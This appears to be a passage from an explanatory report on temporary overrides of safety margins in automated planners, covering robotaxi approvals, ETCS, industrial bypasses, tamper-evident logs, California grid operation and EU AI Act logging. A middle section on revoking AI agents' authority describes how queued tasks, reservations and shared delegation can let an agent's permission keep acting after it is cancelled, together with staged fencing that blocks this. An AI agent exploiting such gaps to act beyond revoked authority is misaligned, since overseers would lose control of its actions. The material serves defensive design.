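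A class approval allows more thought than an individual approval. An assistant has 30 seconds for each car, but someone deciding for the whole district can take five minutes to check the map and call the police. Because the decision covers so many crossings, someone more senior than the assistant should make it.

The drawback of a class approval is that one mistake affects every crossing it covers. If assistants wrongly confirm one crossing in a thousand, they will make about seven mistakes over 7,000 crossings, at different places and times. Suppose a class approval covering all 7,000 also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The long-run average is still seven mistaken crossings per outage, but about 999 in every 1,000 outages would have none and the other would have 7,000, unless somebody noticed and withdrew the approval.

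Cars running the same software can already repeat an error without any class approval. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in one incident on 5 November.

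A company can limit the damage from a bad approval by applying it to a few cars first. It can also keep sending a sample of the covered cases to a person. In the example, checking one in twenty would add six requests a minute to the remaining 40, which is well within the staff's capacity. The checks would give staff a chance to spot a bad approval within minutes.

### New rules and later stoppages

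California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles and meet standards for remote staff, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, or where and in what weather its cars drive. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

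The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department proposed these rules in April 2025, eight months before the outage, and that parts of them carry out a 2024 law. The outage therefore did not prompt the rules, although the department revised the text again in January 2026. The 30-second limit addresses delays like the city's 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't apply to requests from the cars.

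A state bill, SB 1246, comes closer to addressing that problem. It would require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once, according to CalMatters. That requirement would not by itself put more people on duty. The bill was awaiting action in the state Assembly on 19 August 2026 (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

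Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026, after the fireworks. Crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen of them, and some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and some removals took three to four hours. Neither account mentions a backlog of requests, and a faster answer wouldn't have freed a car with no room to move.

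On 18 November at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded San Francisco streets, by the mayor's count, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo's staff tried remotely for half an hour before one passenger's car moved to the right-hand lane. They were already dealing with that car, so a queue for their attention doesn't explain the half-hour. Waymo had tightened its cars' weather limits after the floods in May, which may have made them more likely to stop at water, but the reports don't establish that this caused the November stoppages.

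A class approval would suit floods less well than dark signals, because cars should behave in much the same way at every dark signal in a district, while water that is shallow on one street may be deep enough to strand a car on the next. Before the following storm, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 04:00 on 23 November, and riders had to find another way to travel.

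## Limiting, ending and replacing an override

An approval takes effect only when someone turns it into an instruction the planner can follow, and an imprecise instruction can change more than the authoriser intended. If the dispatcher could only switch the depot's software to "less cautious", that setting would shorten the margin for every van on every route until somebody remembered to switch it back.

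### Putting an override into effect

For the late parcel, the instruction might be:

*Arrival margin at the hospital pharmacy: 15 minutes instead of 30. Van 3 only, for the run leaving at 15:45. Ends when the van arrives or at 17:00, whichever comes first.*

The dispatcher's instruction changes only one margin, so the van's other margins, such as its fuel reserve, keep their base values. The new figure is above the manager's ten-minute floor. The instruction covers one van and one run because the dispatcher judged the risk only for those. Another van might have to pass roadworks she never checked.

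She may add a compensating measure, such as phoning the pharmacist if the forecast arrival is later than 16:50. Some measures change the plan. If she tells the driver to go more slowly, for example, the planner needs the lower speed as a constraint, because a slower trip uses up some of the remaining fifteen minutes.

The planner then plans again, and it may use the freed time for something nobody intended. Software scored on the number of deliveries might add a stop elsewhere and send the van off without the parcel. Before the van leaves, a person or a separate program should check that the new plan includes the parcel, that only the named margin has shrunk, and that the plan still works with the latest forecast, since the request may be twenty minutes old. The old plan stays in force until the new one passes.

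### Finding the value in force

Several overrides can apply to the same margin at once, so the planner needs a rule for choosing between them. This one works for any margin where a larger value is more cautious:

1. List the overrides on this margin that have started and that cover this vehicle, place and task.
2. Remove any that have expired, any that a newer decision has replaced, and any whose justifying condition has failed or can't be confirmed.
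3. If none is left, use the base value.
4. Otherwise, use the largest value left, or the floor if that is larger.

Taking the largest value means that tightening takes precedence over relaxing. If the dispatcher has cut the margin to 15 minutes and a colleague has raised it to 40 because of ice, the van gets 40. The dispatcher may not know about the ice. If she does, and the parcel is urgent enough, someone with the authority can explicitly replace the 40. Tightenings also need an expiry, or they can stay in force after the ice has gone.

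Planning software should never add two relaxations of the same margin together. If one dispatcher takes 10 minutes off a 30-minute margin for a late parcel and another takes 10 off for a detour, software that subtracts both leaves 10 minutes, which neither dispatcher approved. An override should therefore state the new margin ("20 minutes") rather than the change ("10 minutes less"). Two overrides of 20 minutes then leave a margin of 20. A dispatcher who wants a shorter margin has to replace the existing override by name, and so has to look at it first.

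This rule handles one margin at a time. Two dispatchers could relax two different margins on the same trip, without taking either below its floor, and together exceed the risk that the manager accepts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with a purchase. A person lets an AI agent buy one item, and the agent shares the job with another agent. If each may buy one item, together they can buy two, and checking either agent alone would not reveal the problem. The remedy is a shared record in which one agent reserves the purchase and leaves none for the other. A depot could keep a similar record of the risk its dispatchers have already used on each trip.

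### When an override expires

A time limit is the simplest way to end an override. The planner needs only a clock, so the limit works even if the radio link fails or the dispatcher goes home. Some systems, such as a building-control system that Schneider Electric supports, allow permanent overrides unless an engineer sets a maximum duration. Setting the maximum to zero also allows permanent overrides, which could surprise an engineer who meant to allow no overrides.

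An override can end as soon as an event completes its purpose. The override ends when the van reaches the pharmacy, so the van's next trip starts with the full margin even if 17:00 is still an hour away.

An override should also end when the condition that justified it no longer holds. If the dispatcher cut the margin because a live traffic feed had made forecasts more accurate, the cut should end when the feed fails. The planner should treat the feed as failed when no data arrives, since a broken feed may not send an error message.

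A change that nobody listed in advance is harder to detect. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, proposes that people set the boundaries within which a machine-learning system acts, and revise them at human speed while the system works at its own speed. In one of his examples, software that bans propaganda accounts can stop and wait for human review if a statistical test finds that the accounts' behaviour has shifted. Similarly, a planner could suspend an override when recent forecast errors no longer resemble earlier ones. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stopgap.

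Machine-safety controllers combine several of these ways to end an override. ABB supplies a software block for light curtains, which stop a machine when something crosses a beam. If a pallet gets stuck in the beam, an operator can override the curtain to move it out. The override ends when the beam and its sensors are clear, the maximum time runs out, or the operator's start signal stops.

If the work isn't finished when an override expires, renewing it should be a fresh decision. Risk builds up over repeated renewals, as it did when the racetrack planner took a new allowance for the second curve. Each request should therefore include the total risk so far, the current forecast, and the reason the earlier period wasn't enough.

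### A two-hour override and a worse forecast

Suppose the depot sends vans to the pharmacy all afternoon, and the manager accepts a 5 per cent chance of each van being late. The base margin is 30 minutes. With the live traffic feed, forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9 minutes, so a van with a 15-minute margin has a 4.8 per cent chance of being late. At 14:00 the dispatcher relaxes the margin to 15 minutes for two hours.

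At 14:40 a new forecast predicts patchy fog, and the standard deviation rises to 15 minutes. If the margin stayed at 15 minutes, the risk would be 16 per cent. The dispatcher replaces the override with one of 25 minutes, which brings the risk back to 4.8 per cent, and sets it to end at 15:30 because she doesn't trust the forecast beyond then. Later the fog thickens, and the manager raises the margin to 40 minutes until 15:50.

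| Time | What happens | Margin in force |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Override A starts: 15 minutes, until 16:00 | 15 min |
| 14:40 | Override B replaces A: 25 minutes, until 15:30 | 25 min |
| 15:10 | The manager tightens the margin: 40 minutes, until 15:50 | 40 min |
| 15:30 | B expires | 40 min |
| 15:50 | The tightening expires | 30 min |
| 16:00 | A would have expired | 30 min |

At 15:50, a program that looks for any override whose end time has not yet passed could find A, which has ten minutes left, and wrongly cut the margin to 15 minutes. To prevent this, replacing A must end it permanently, not just suspend it while B lasts. If the manager revises the base value, that should also end the cut until somebody approves it again, because anyone who approved a cut from 30 minutes to 15 did so assuming a base value of 30.

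A van that left at 14:35 is already on the road when the margin rises to 25 minutes, and it can't recover the missing ten minutes. If the planner applied the new value to that van, it would find no acceptable plan and might call the van back, which would guarantee a failed delivery. For deliveries, it is enough to apply the new value only to vans that haven't left.

### When an override ends in mid-action

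That solution doesn't work for a machine that still has to get itself to safety. Suppose an underwater robot must normally return to its ship with at least 30 per cent of its battery charge. A supervisor lowers this minimum to 20 per cent until 15:00 to allow extra sampling. At 15:00 the robot is still on the seabed with 33 per cent, and the trip back will use 9 per cent. It can return with 24 per cent, which was acceptable a minute earlier, but no plan can now meet the restored 30 per cent minimum.

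Restoring the more cautious value can make the robot less safe if the planner then rejects every plan, because the robot stays where it is and keeps using power. If hovering uses 1 per cent of the battery every five minutes, then after twenty minutes the robot can no longer return with even 20 per cent left.

One remedy is to let the robot reach a safe state first. From 15:00 it may not start new sampling, but the 20 per cent value still applies to the trip back. In effect, the supervisor has approved a second override in advance, which covers only the return to the ship and has its own time limit. Without that time limit, the return could become an unapproved extension.

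Another is to restore the margin gradually. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 15 metres a second has been following the car in front at a distance of 2 seconds instead of the usual 3. When the override ends, the robotaxi is 15 metres too close. If the planner tries to correct this at once, it will brake hard with traffic behind it. It could instead raise the required distance steadily:

m(t) = m₁ + (m₀ − m₁) × t/R

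where m₁ is the temporary value, m₀ the base value, t the time since expiry and R the time allowed for the return. If R is 20 seconds, the required distance is 2.5 seconds after ten seconds, and the robotaxi has to drive only about 0.75 metres a second slower than the car in front. This works because a car can rebuild its following distance. The robot can't recharge on the seabed, so gradual restoration would not help it.

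The authoriser can also refuse any override that has no planned safe ending. For the robot, the planner would have to show before the dive that the robot could be back on the ship by 15:00. If a sample takes 20 minutes and the return takes 15, the robot cannot start a sample after 14:25. The robot gets less work done this way, but this seems the best general rule because the other two remedies work only if somebody has prepared them.

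A planned finish time doesn't help if the override ends early, for instance because a sensor fails or somebody tightens the margin. The robot therefore needs a way home from every point in the plan. Huang and colleagues' truck planner similarly sets aside enough of its risk budget for an emergency stop after each action.

The rule for finding the value in force also needs an exception for when no route to safety meets that value. The planner should then take the route that keeps the most margin and alert a person, even if that margin is below the floor. The floor limits what people may approve, but a battery may not have enough charge left to meet it.

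Stopping is a safe way to end an override on some machines, such as a conveyor with a pallet stuck in a light curtain's beam, but it is less suitable for a robotaxi in a junction. Phoenix Contact's *MaxOverrideTime input* describes a timer for overriding a light curtain, initially set to 60 seconds. If the override isn't complete when the time runs out, the controller switches its output to a defined safe state and reports an error. The timer keeps running when the operator pauses, so pausing can't extend the override.

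### The European Train Control System

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and its end of authority, the point where its permission to move ends. If the train passes that point, ETCS applies the brakes automatically. In some faults, the signaller may want the train to go past it anyway, so ETCS has an override. The override uses no AI and suspends one automatic stop rather than gradually reducing a margin, but it shows how tightly a design can limit an override.

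The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, part of a handbook for drivers, describes the procedure. The signaller gives the driver a formal instruction for that particular stopping point. The driver checks the speed limit, selects the override on the cab display and drives on, and is then fully responsible for driving the train. The display accepts the selection only if the train is moving slowly enough, is in a suitable mode and has valid train data. The software enforces the limits of the override but does not check for the signaller's instruction, so only the rulebook requires the override to be authorised.

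The speed, distance and time limits are "national values". Each rail network sends them to trains that enter it and may change them from one area to another, according to the European Railway Agency's *National values* (2023). The driver can't adjust them. DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022) lists the values for Germany, and Trafikverket's *Signaleringsprinciper. Nationella värden ERTMS* (2015) lists those for Sweden.

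| Limit while the override is active | Germany, level 2 | Germany, level 1 | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance | 400 m | 400 m | 100 m |
| Time | 255 s | 255 s | 60 s |
| Time to cover the distance at full permitted speed | 36 s | 72 s | 9 s |

A moving train usually reaches the distance limit long before the time limit, which is mainly for trains that have not set off or are barely moving. Because Sweden's distance limit is shorter, a train standing 150 metres before the stopping point can pass it with one override in Germany, but in Sweden the override would end 50 metres short. On German lines where a train is about to change to an older national system, the limits drop to 5 metres and 5 seconds.

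Under the handbook, the override ends when the first of seven conditions occurs. Two are the time and distance limits. Passing the stopping point also ends the override, because its purpose is complete. An order to stop ends it because the stricter instruction takes precedence. Ordinary permission to proceed ends it because the train no longer needs an exception. The override also ends if the train runs beyond the distance allowed in the mode where the driver is responsible, or switches to certain other modes.

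If the override ends before the train has passed the stopping point, the handbook requires the driver to activate it again but doesn't expressly require a new instruction from the signaller. A planner that worked this way would let the operator renew an expired override without a new decision by the authoriser.

ETCS also handles the period after an override expires well. Once past the stopping point, the train usually continues in "staff responsible" mode until it reaches a place where normal operation can resume. In this mode, the driver watches the line and the system enforces a low speed, which is 40 kilometres an hour on German level 2 lines. Sweden also limits travel in this mode to 10 kilometres, while Germany sets no distance limit.

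### Bypassing industrial safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which are sensors, controllers and valves that bring a process to a safe state when pressure or temperature goes too high. To test or repair one of these devices, staff may have to bypass it while the plant keeps running. The international standard IEC 61511 sets conditions for such bypasses. Like ETCS, these systems involve no AI planner.

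Clause 16.2.3, which Schneider Electric reproduces in a product document, requires compensating measures while the safety system is disabled or degraded, with limits on matters such as duration and process conditions. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. The plant must review this information regularly. According to the trade website Instrumentation Tools, clause 16.2.4 allows a plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has covered the compensating measures and found the risk reduction adequate.

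Requiring instructions for removing the bypass is especially useful for planners because restoring a protection can cause problems. A repaired sensor that has not settled might shut down the plant as soon as staff reconnect it, just as a restored battery margin can strand a robot.

A plant also needs a way to calculate the maximum time. Process Improvement Institute's *Using Time At Risk to set time limit for bypassing an IPL* (2022) treats the failure probability of a protection layer as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A layer that nominally fails once in 100 demands still counts as that grade until its failure probability passes about 0.032, halfway to one in ten on a logarithmic scale. A plant could turn this into a time limit. If p is the normal failure probability and f the share of the year that the layer spends in bypass, its average failure probability is

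p + (1 − p)f

If a layer fails once in 100 demands (p = 0.01), its average probability of failure stays below 0.032 as long as it is out of service for no more than about eight days a year. The limit is shorter for layers the plant relies on more, and for one that fails once in 1,000 demands, the same reasoning allows only about 19 hours a year.

The layer gives no protection during those eight days, which the yearly average does not show. If the process is unstable on those days, the danger is much greater than the average suggests. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* advises caution in issuing bypass permits at such times and calls for compensating measures that close any gap in risk the bypass opens. It also warns that time pressure can lead the people issuing permits to decide that a job "seems OK to proceed".

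A written limit works only if people or equipment enforce it. Deshpande, an engineer at the oil company Total, warns in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* that a bypass that outlasts its maximum time can compromise safety. He blames poor management of bypasses on missing safety information, operators' lack of awareness and a culture that puts production first. ETCS relies less on people's memory, because the equipment on the train ends the override. A planner can also end an override automatically, as long as its designers have prepared a safe way to return to the base value.

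### Revoking an AI agent's authority

Research on AI agents explains more exactly why a permission can still have effects after it ends. These agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that act by calling other programs, for example to send a message or place an order. An agent may hold a digital credential that proves its permission, and may pass some of its authority to other agents.

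*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for checking each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. A planner could likewise look up the margin in force before every action. If it looked only once, when it made the plan, it could keep using a 15-minute margin after the override had ended.

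*Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that act in people's online accounts, proposes that withdrawing permission should cancel the agent's active credentials and stop any pending automated work. That is a sensible aim, but Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that it can be hard to achieve. In their example, an agent puts a task in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. A controller then cancels the agent's work, revokes its credential and sees its program close. But the task is still in the queue, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a completed action.

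The depot could have the same problem. Suppose the planner sends a route based on the shorter margin to a driver's tablet at 15:29, and the override ends at 15:30. The route will still be on the tablet after the override is deleted from the planner.

Zhu and Wang's method ends a permission in stages:

1. A central record raises the permission's version number, so that nobody can issue new authority under the old one.
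2. Every service that can carry out a protected action puts up a "fence" and rejects later requests that depend on the old version.
3. Each service accounts for its unfinished work and for actions it accepted before its fence went up.
4. A checker compares the messages sent between services with those received, because a message can be in transit while the queues at both ends are empty.

After the controller tries to revoke a permission, either the permission can cause no further protected action, it still can, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the status counts as unknown, however long the controller waits. A worker that also has valid permission from someone else can continue only after the system formally moves its work to that permission.

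In the tests, cancelling the work without fences let a late action through in both runs, and changing only the version number did so in one run. Fences blocked the late action in all four runs that used them, including one with a restart and one with an outdated process. A separate checker accepted all 17 recorded runs and rejected 44 deliberately altered ones. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the method's logic but don't show how it would perform with services that fail or report incorrectly.

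A service may also still accept an old request after the version number goes up but before the last fence is in place. How much revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, and revocation can't recall information that somebody has already received. At the depot, staff can delete a route that is still in the queue, but once the van has left, they can only redirect it.

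For physical machines, a fence may also block the command needed to finish a dangerous movement safely. If a robot arm is holding a load over a walkway when its permission ends, rejecting all further commands leaves the load there. Zhu and Wang exclude physical effects from what their method certifies. A planner that uses the method would need a separate permission to put the load down, and the fence would have to let that command through.

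## Recording overrides and holding people to account

When an override ends, the planner returns to its base value and no longer needs the details, but people may. If the van reaches the pharmacy at 17:05, the manager will want to know who held it back and what the dispatcher could see when she agreed. By the next morning the traffic forecast will have changed and nobody will remember the earlier one exactly, so the answers have to come from a record made at the time.

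### What a record should contain

This is a completed record for the late parcel. The loading supervisor asked for the override and the dispatcher approved it.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | What would the planner have done? | Van 3 leaves at 15:30 without the parcel and arrives at 16:30 |
| Base and temporary values | How much margin did somebody give up? | 30 minutes; 15 minutes |
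| Evidence seen | What did the authoriser know? | Forecast at 15:22: 60 minutes, clear weather. In past records, 1 trip in 12 overran by more than 15 minutes |
| Reason | Why was a smaller margin acceptable? | Added risk accepted: parcel holds dressings that a ward needs this evening |
| Requester | Who wanted the override? | Loading supervisor, 15:24 |
| Authoriser | Who approved it, and did they have the right? | Duty dispatcher, 15:27; may go down to 10 minutes |
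| Scope | Where did it apply? | Arrival margin at the hospital pharmacy, Van 3, 15:45 run only |
| Compensating measure | What extra precaution applied? | Phone the pharmacist if the forecast arrival passes 16:50 |
| Expiry | When should it have ended, and did it? | On arrival or at 17:00; ended on arrival |
| Replaced | Was another override in force? | None |
| Outcome | What happened? | Left at 15:45, arrived at 16:52 with the parcel. Dispatcher phoned the pharmacist at 16:31 |

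The evidence field should hold a copy of the forecast, because a link would open whatever version is current later. When giving the reason, the dispatcher first states whether they had better information or accepted more risk, because a reviewer would check different evidence in each case.

This van arrived in time, but eleven out of twelve vans with the same margin would too, so its arrival is weak evidence that the dispatcher judged well.

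The depot should also record the requests she refuses. If the log contains only approvals, a reviewer can't tell whether she agreed to three requests out of four or three out of forty.

An authoriser with thirty seconds to decide cannot fill in eleven fields. The software already has most of this information and can enter it automatically, so the authoriser need only add the reason and any compensating measure. In an emergency, the authoriser can complete the record after acting. For example, the operator of an American nuclear plant may act first when departing from the plant's licence under the emergency rule, but section 50.72 of the federal regulations requires the operator to tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

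### Protecting the record from later changes

After an accident, somebody may want the log to show a different forecast or an earlier approval. One protection is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

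hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If somebody changes "1 trip in 12" to "1 trip in 100" in entry 40, the fingerprints of entry 40 and every later entry no longer match. A dispatcher who finds an honest mistake adds a correction that refers to the old entry, and both stay in the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards. To guard against this, the depot can send its latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as the hospital or an insurer. The outsider learns nothing about the deliveries, but a rewritten log won't match the fingerprints they hold. Entries added since the last hourly fingerprint can still be changed undetected.

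Linking log entries doesn't ensure that they are true. If a dispatcher enters a false forecast, the log preserves it, and only a comparison with other data, such as actual trip times, would expose it.

### Reasons in words and in codes

Free text lets people explain an unusual override in their own words, but the explanations are hard to count. One dispatcher might write "ice", another "frost on the hill" and a third "same as yesterday". A search for "ice" would miss the last two and wrongly include "service delay", because "service" contains "ice". Some entries give two reasons, such as "late parcel, road clear", without showing whether either would have been enough alone. A language model could sort the entries into groups, but somebody would have to check a sample, and the model couldn't recover what the writer left out.

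Fixed codes are easy to count, but a broad code can cover several problems. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's electricity grid, logs a reason, such as "software limitation", each time its staff manually order a power plant to run or stop. According to CAISO's *Exceptional Dispatch Report* (2023), "software limitation" can apply when a plant that shut down at night would have to stay off for 24 hours and so couldn't run the next day. Operators also used it when the system that sends shut-down instructions failed and they had to send one themselves. Better planning software might solve the first problem and a more reliable connection the second, but the number of "software limitation" entries doesn't show which is more common. A narrower code with a sentence of explanation would let reviewers count the cases and still understand them.

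### How California schedules its electricity

CAISO serves 32 million consumers and about 80 per cent of California's demand, according to its *Key Statistics* (2026). Its market software is a planner that works by mathematical optimisation. Owners of power plants and batteries offer electricity at a price, and the software looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line. In simplified form, it minimises

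Σ cᵢgᵢ

subject to

Σ gᵢ = D, and fₗ ≤ Fₗ for every line l

where gᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is its price, D is the forecast demand, fₗ is the flow the software calculates for line l, and Fₗ is that line's limit. The software makes a schedule the day before and another a little over an hour before each hour begins. It then updates the schedule every 15 minutes and again every five. Operators can change both the limits and the demand forecast by hand.

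For example, a town needs 500 megawatts (MW). Distant plants charge $30 per megawatt-hour, but the line from them can carry only 400 MW. A plant in the town charges $80. The software takes 400 MW from the distant plants and 100 MW from the local one, which costs $20,000 an hour.

Measurements then show that the line carries 40 MW more than the software calculates. A schedule of 400 MW would overload it, so the operator lowers the limit in the software to 360 MW. She takes off another 20 MW in case the difference grows. With the limit at 340 MW, the town's electricity costs $23,000 an hour. Of the extra $3,000, $2,000 is the cost of correcting the software's error and $1,000 is the cost of the added margin.

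A log entry of "340 MW instead of 400" doesn't show how much of the 60 MW reduction is caution and how much corrects an error in the software's calculation. A colleague who thinks it is all caution might restore the 400 MW limit and overload the line. A correction can also be mistaken for a relaxation of the margin. If the line carried 40 MW less than the software calculated, the operator could raise the software's limit to 440 MW without using any margin.

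### Adjusting transmission limits

CAISO's operators adjust limits in this way on lines, or groups of lines, that keep reaching them. CAISO's *Market Manual Adjustment* (2026), part of its market report for January 2026, gives four reasons:

- to bring calculated flows into line with actual ones
- to allow for differences between the day-ahead, 15-minute and 5-minute runs
- to keep a reliability margin on certain lines
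- to adjust margins on lines with faulty measurements

Only the reliability margin clearly tightens the limit. Matching calculated flows to actual ones corrects an input and can tighten or loosen the limit, as in the town example. The other two reasons don't indicate whether the limit becomes tighter or looser.

For each constraint, the report charts how much of the month an adjusted limit was in force, along with the smallest and largest values used. It doesn't give a total for all constraints or distinguish time under relaxed limits from time under tightened ones. Suppose operators adjusted one limit for 60 per cent of the month, to values between 85 and 110 per cent of normal. They could have kept it below normal for nearly all of that time, or above. To show which, the report would need to include the hours below normal and the hours above.

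The charts can also make adjustments look rarer than they are, because the percentage is a share of the whole month, even if CAISO enforced the limit for only part of it. If CAISO enforced a limit for a quarter of the month and adjusted it for all of that time, the chart would show 25 per cent.

More detail is available on manual dispatch, in which operators tell a particular plant to run or change its output, mostly because of constraints that the software doesn't model. This replaces part of the plan rather than relaxing a margin. Manual dispatch totalled 156,062 megawatt-hours in January 2026. Operators logged planned transmission outages as the reason for 68.5 per cent of it, plant testing for 15.9 per cent and voltage support for 8.7 per cent. The volume had hardly changed since December, but CAISO (2026) reports that the extra payments for manual dispatch fell from about $3.8 million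 to $2.1 million, so volume alone is a poor guide to cost.

The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), from CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, puts manual dispatch at 0.41 per cent of demand in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024. Operators can also block an instruction before it reaches a plant, for instance when the software has used bad data. About 63 per cent of the start, stop and changeover instructions they blocked in CAISO's area in 2025 would have shut a plant down. Blocking a shutdown leaves more supply available, so most of these interventions probably added caution.

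### Raising the demand forecast

The largest published adjustments are to the demand forecast. If the forecast is 30,000 MW and an operator enters 31,400 MW, the software schedules an extra 1,400 MW of supply. If the original forecast was right, the extra supply is a safety margin, so raising the forecast makes the plan more conservative.

CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring found that in 2025 the average adjustment between 18:00 and 19:00 was about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market, enough power for at least a million homes. The average for the same hour was 430 MW in the 5-minute market, so most of the added demand was gone by the last run. The difference helped push prices higher in the 15-minute market.

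These adjustments grew sharply in 2017. In 2025 their evening peak was about 400 MW lower than in the two previous years, but their morning peak rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW. The evening peak fell further, to just over 1,000 MW, in the last three months of the year, according to the department's *2025 Q4 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) calls the practice "ubiquitous" and reports that a pilot begun in late December 2025 reduced it significantly in the hour-ahead run. The result is encouraging, but it covers about a month of winter operation and comes from the organisation running the pilot.

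The monitoring department says the adjustments are meant to correct for errors in the model and to keep spare capacity ready for a rapid rise in demand. As with the town's power line, a single number combines a correction and a margin, so the average of 1,400 MW doesn't show how cautious the operators were.

CAISO describes another adjustment more clearly. After the day-ahead market, it can add to the forecast to cover uncertainty about demand and about wind and solar output. It sets the size of the addition by choosing which percentile of the possible forecast error to cover. In 2025 it chose the 97.5th percentile on 4 per cent of days, the 75th on 11 per cent and the 50th on 33 per cent, and it added nothing on the other 52 per cent. If the percentiles are accurate, a reviewer can see how much risk CAISO accepted each day, which a figure in megawatts wouldn't show.

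California's published figures are therefore much better evidence of how operators add caution than of how they relax it.

### The import restriction of 2023

The Western Energy Imbalance Market lets CAISO and neighbouring grids trade electricity at short notice. CAISO's hour-ahead run relies on some imports from this market, but the 5-minute market recalculates them, and some may never arrive.

On the evening of 20 July 2023, imports were 500 to 700 MW below the hour-ahead schedule for about twenty minutes, according to CAISO's *Operational Surprises* (2024). The total shortfall peaked at 1,524 MW, so missing imports would explain less than half of it. CAISO declared an energy emergency and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use to do so. Conditions were back to normal within an hour.

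According to CAISO's *CEO Report* (2023), operators concluded the next day that their supply margins had been too small and raised the demand forecast. On 25 July they raised it by about 2,500 MW. But the software could meet the added demand with more provisional imports, which might also fail to arrive.

From 26 July, operators therefore set most of these imports to zero in the hour-ahead and 15-minute runs during the evening peak. The software then had to rely on plants in CAISO's own area and on trades fixed for the whole hour. The 5-minute market could still import freely, and the monitoring department's *Q3 2023 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2024) shows that substantial imports flowed during the restricted hours. Setting the imports to zero assumed the worst case, and a smaller reduction might have been enough on many evenings.

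The restriction also affected neighbouring grids. When it began on 26 July, CAISO's scheduled imports fell by more than 3,000 MW and its hourly exports by about 2,900 MW. Over the quarter, congestion towards CAISO lowered 15-minute prices in most neighbouring areas by roughly $10 per megawatt-hour. In *July 2023 emergencies and transfer limitations*, CAISO's director of market performance, Bautista Alderete (2024), acknowledges that the schedules were less efficient but says the restriction did not harm other areas' ability to balance supply and demand, because each must have enough capacity for its own needs. His argument addresses the concern about reliability more fully than the one about lost sales.

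CAISO both runs the wider market and balances supply and demand in its own area. Supporters of a competing market argue that this creates a conflict of interest, according to RTO Insider's *load bias*. Those supporters have an interest in making that argument, but an operator in this position still has good reason to explain publicly why it restricts trade.

The restriction applied until 16 November, typically for five hours a day. RTO Insider's *DMM* (2024) reports that the monitoring department said it was "not clear" why the restriction had continued so long.

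In July 2024, Bautista Alderete explained that CAISO had kept the restriction until it could fix three problems, though he did not present this as a reply to the department. CAISO's software displayed the wrong amount of available power, market participants could avoid following cuts to their exports, and inconsistent treatment of trades with neighbouring grids made congestion worse. CAISO had dealt with all three by 16 November.

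This is a plausible reason for the end date, but it differs from the reason for starting. In July the main concern was that imports might not arrive, which is a separate problem from a faulty display or traders who ignored export cuts. If CAISO had set an expiry and published its reasons at each renewal, the department could have seen why the restriction was still in force. A clear statement of scope would also have helped, since the department says the restriction applied for about five hours a day, while Bautista Alderete gives 18:00 to 21:00, adjusted over the season.

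The faulty display also matters for judging the operators, because CAISO notes that they had to act on what they understood at the time. A reviewer can take that into account only if the record includes the figures the operators saw. If it includes only the true amount of available power, a reasonable decision could look careless.

CAISO has since begun notifying market participants when it limits these transfers. Bautista Alderete said it might limit them again, though it had not needed to in the previous three weeks of a long heatwave.

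### Logging under the EU AI Act

California's grid is outside the EU AI Act, but the Act will require logs for similar systems in Europe. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the maker monitor the system after sale and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

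Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation using the system. That organisation must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

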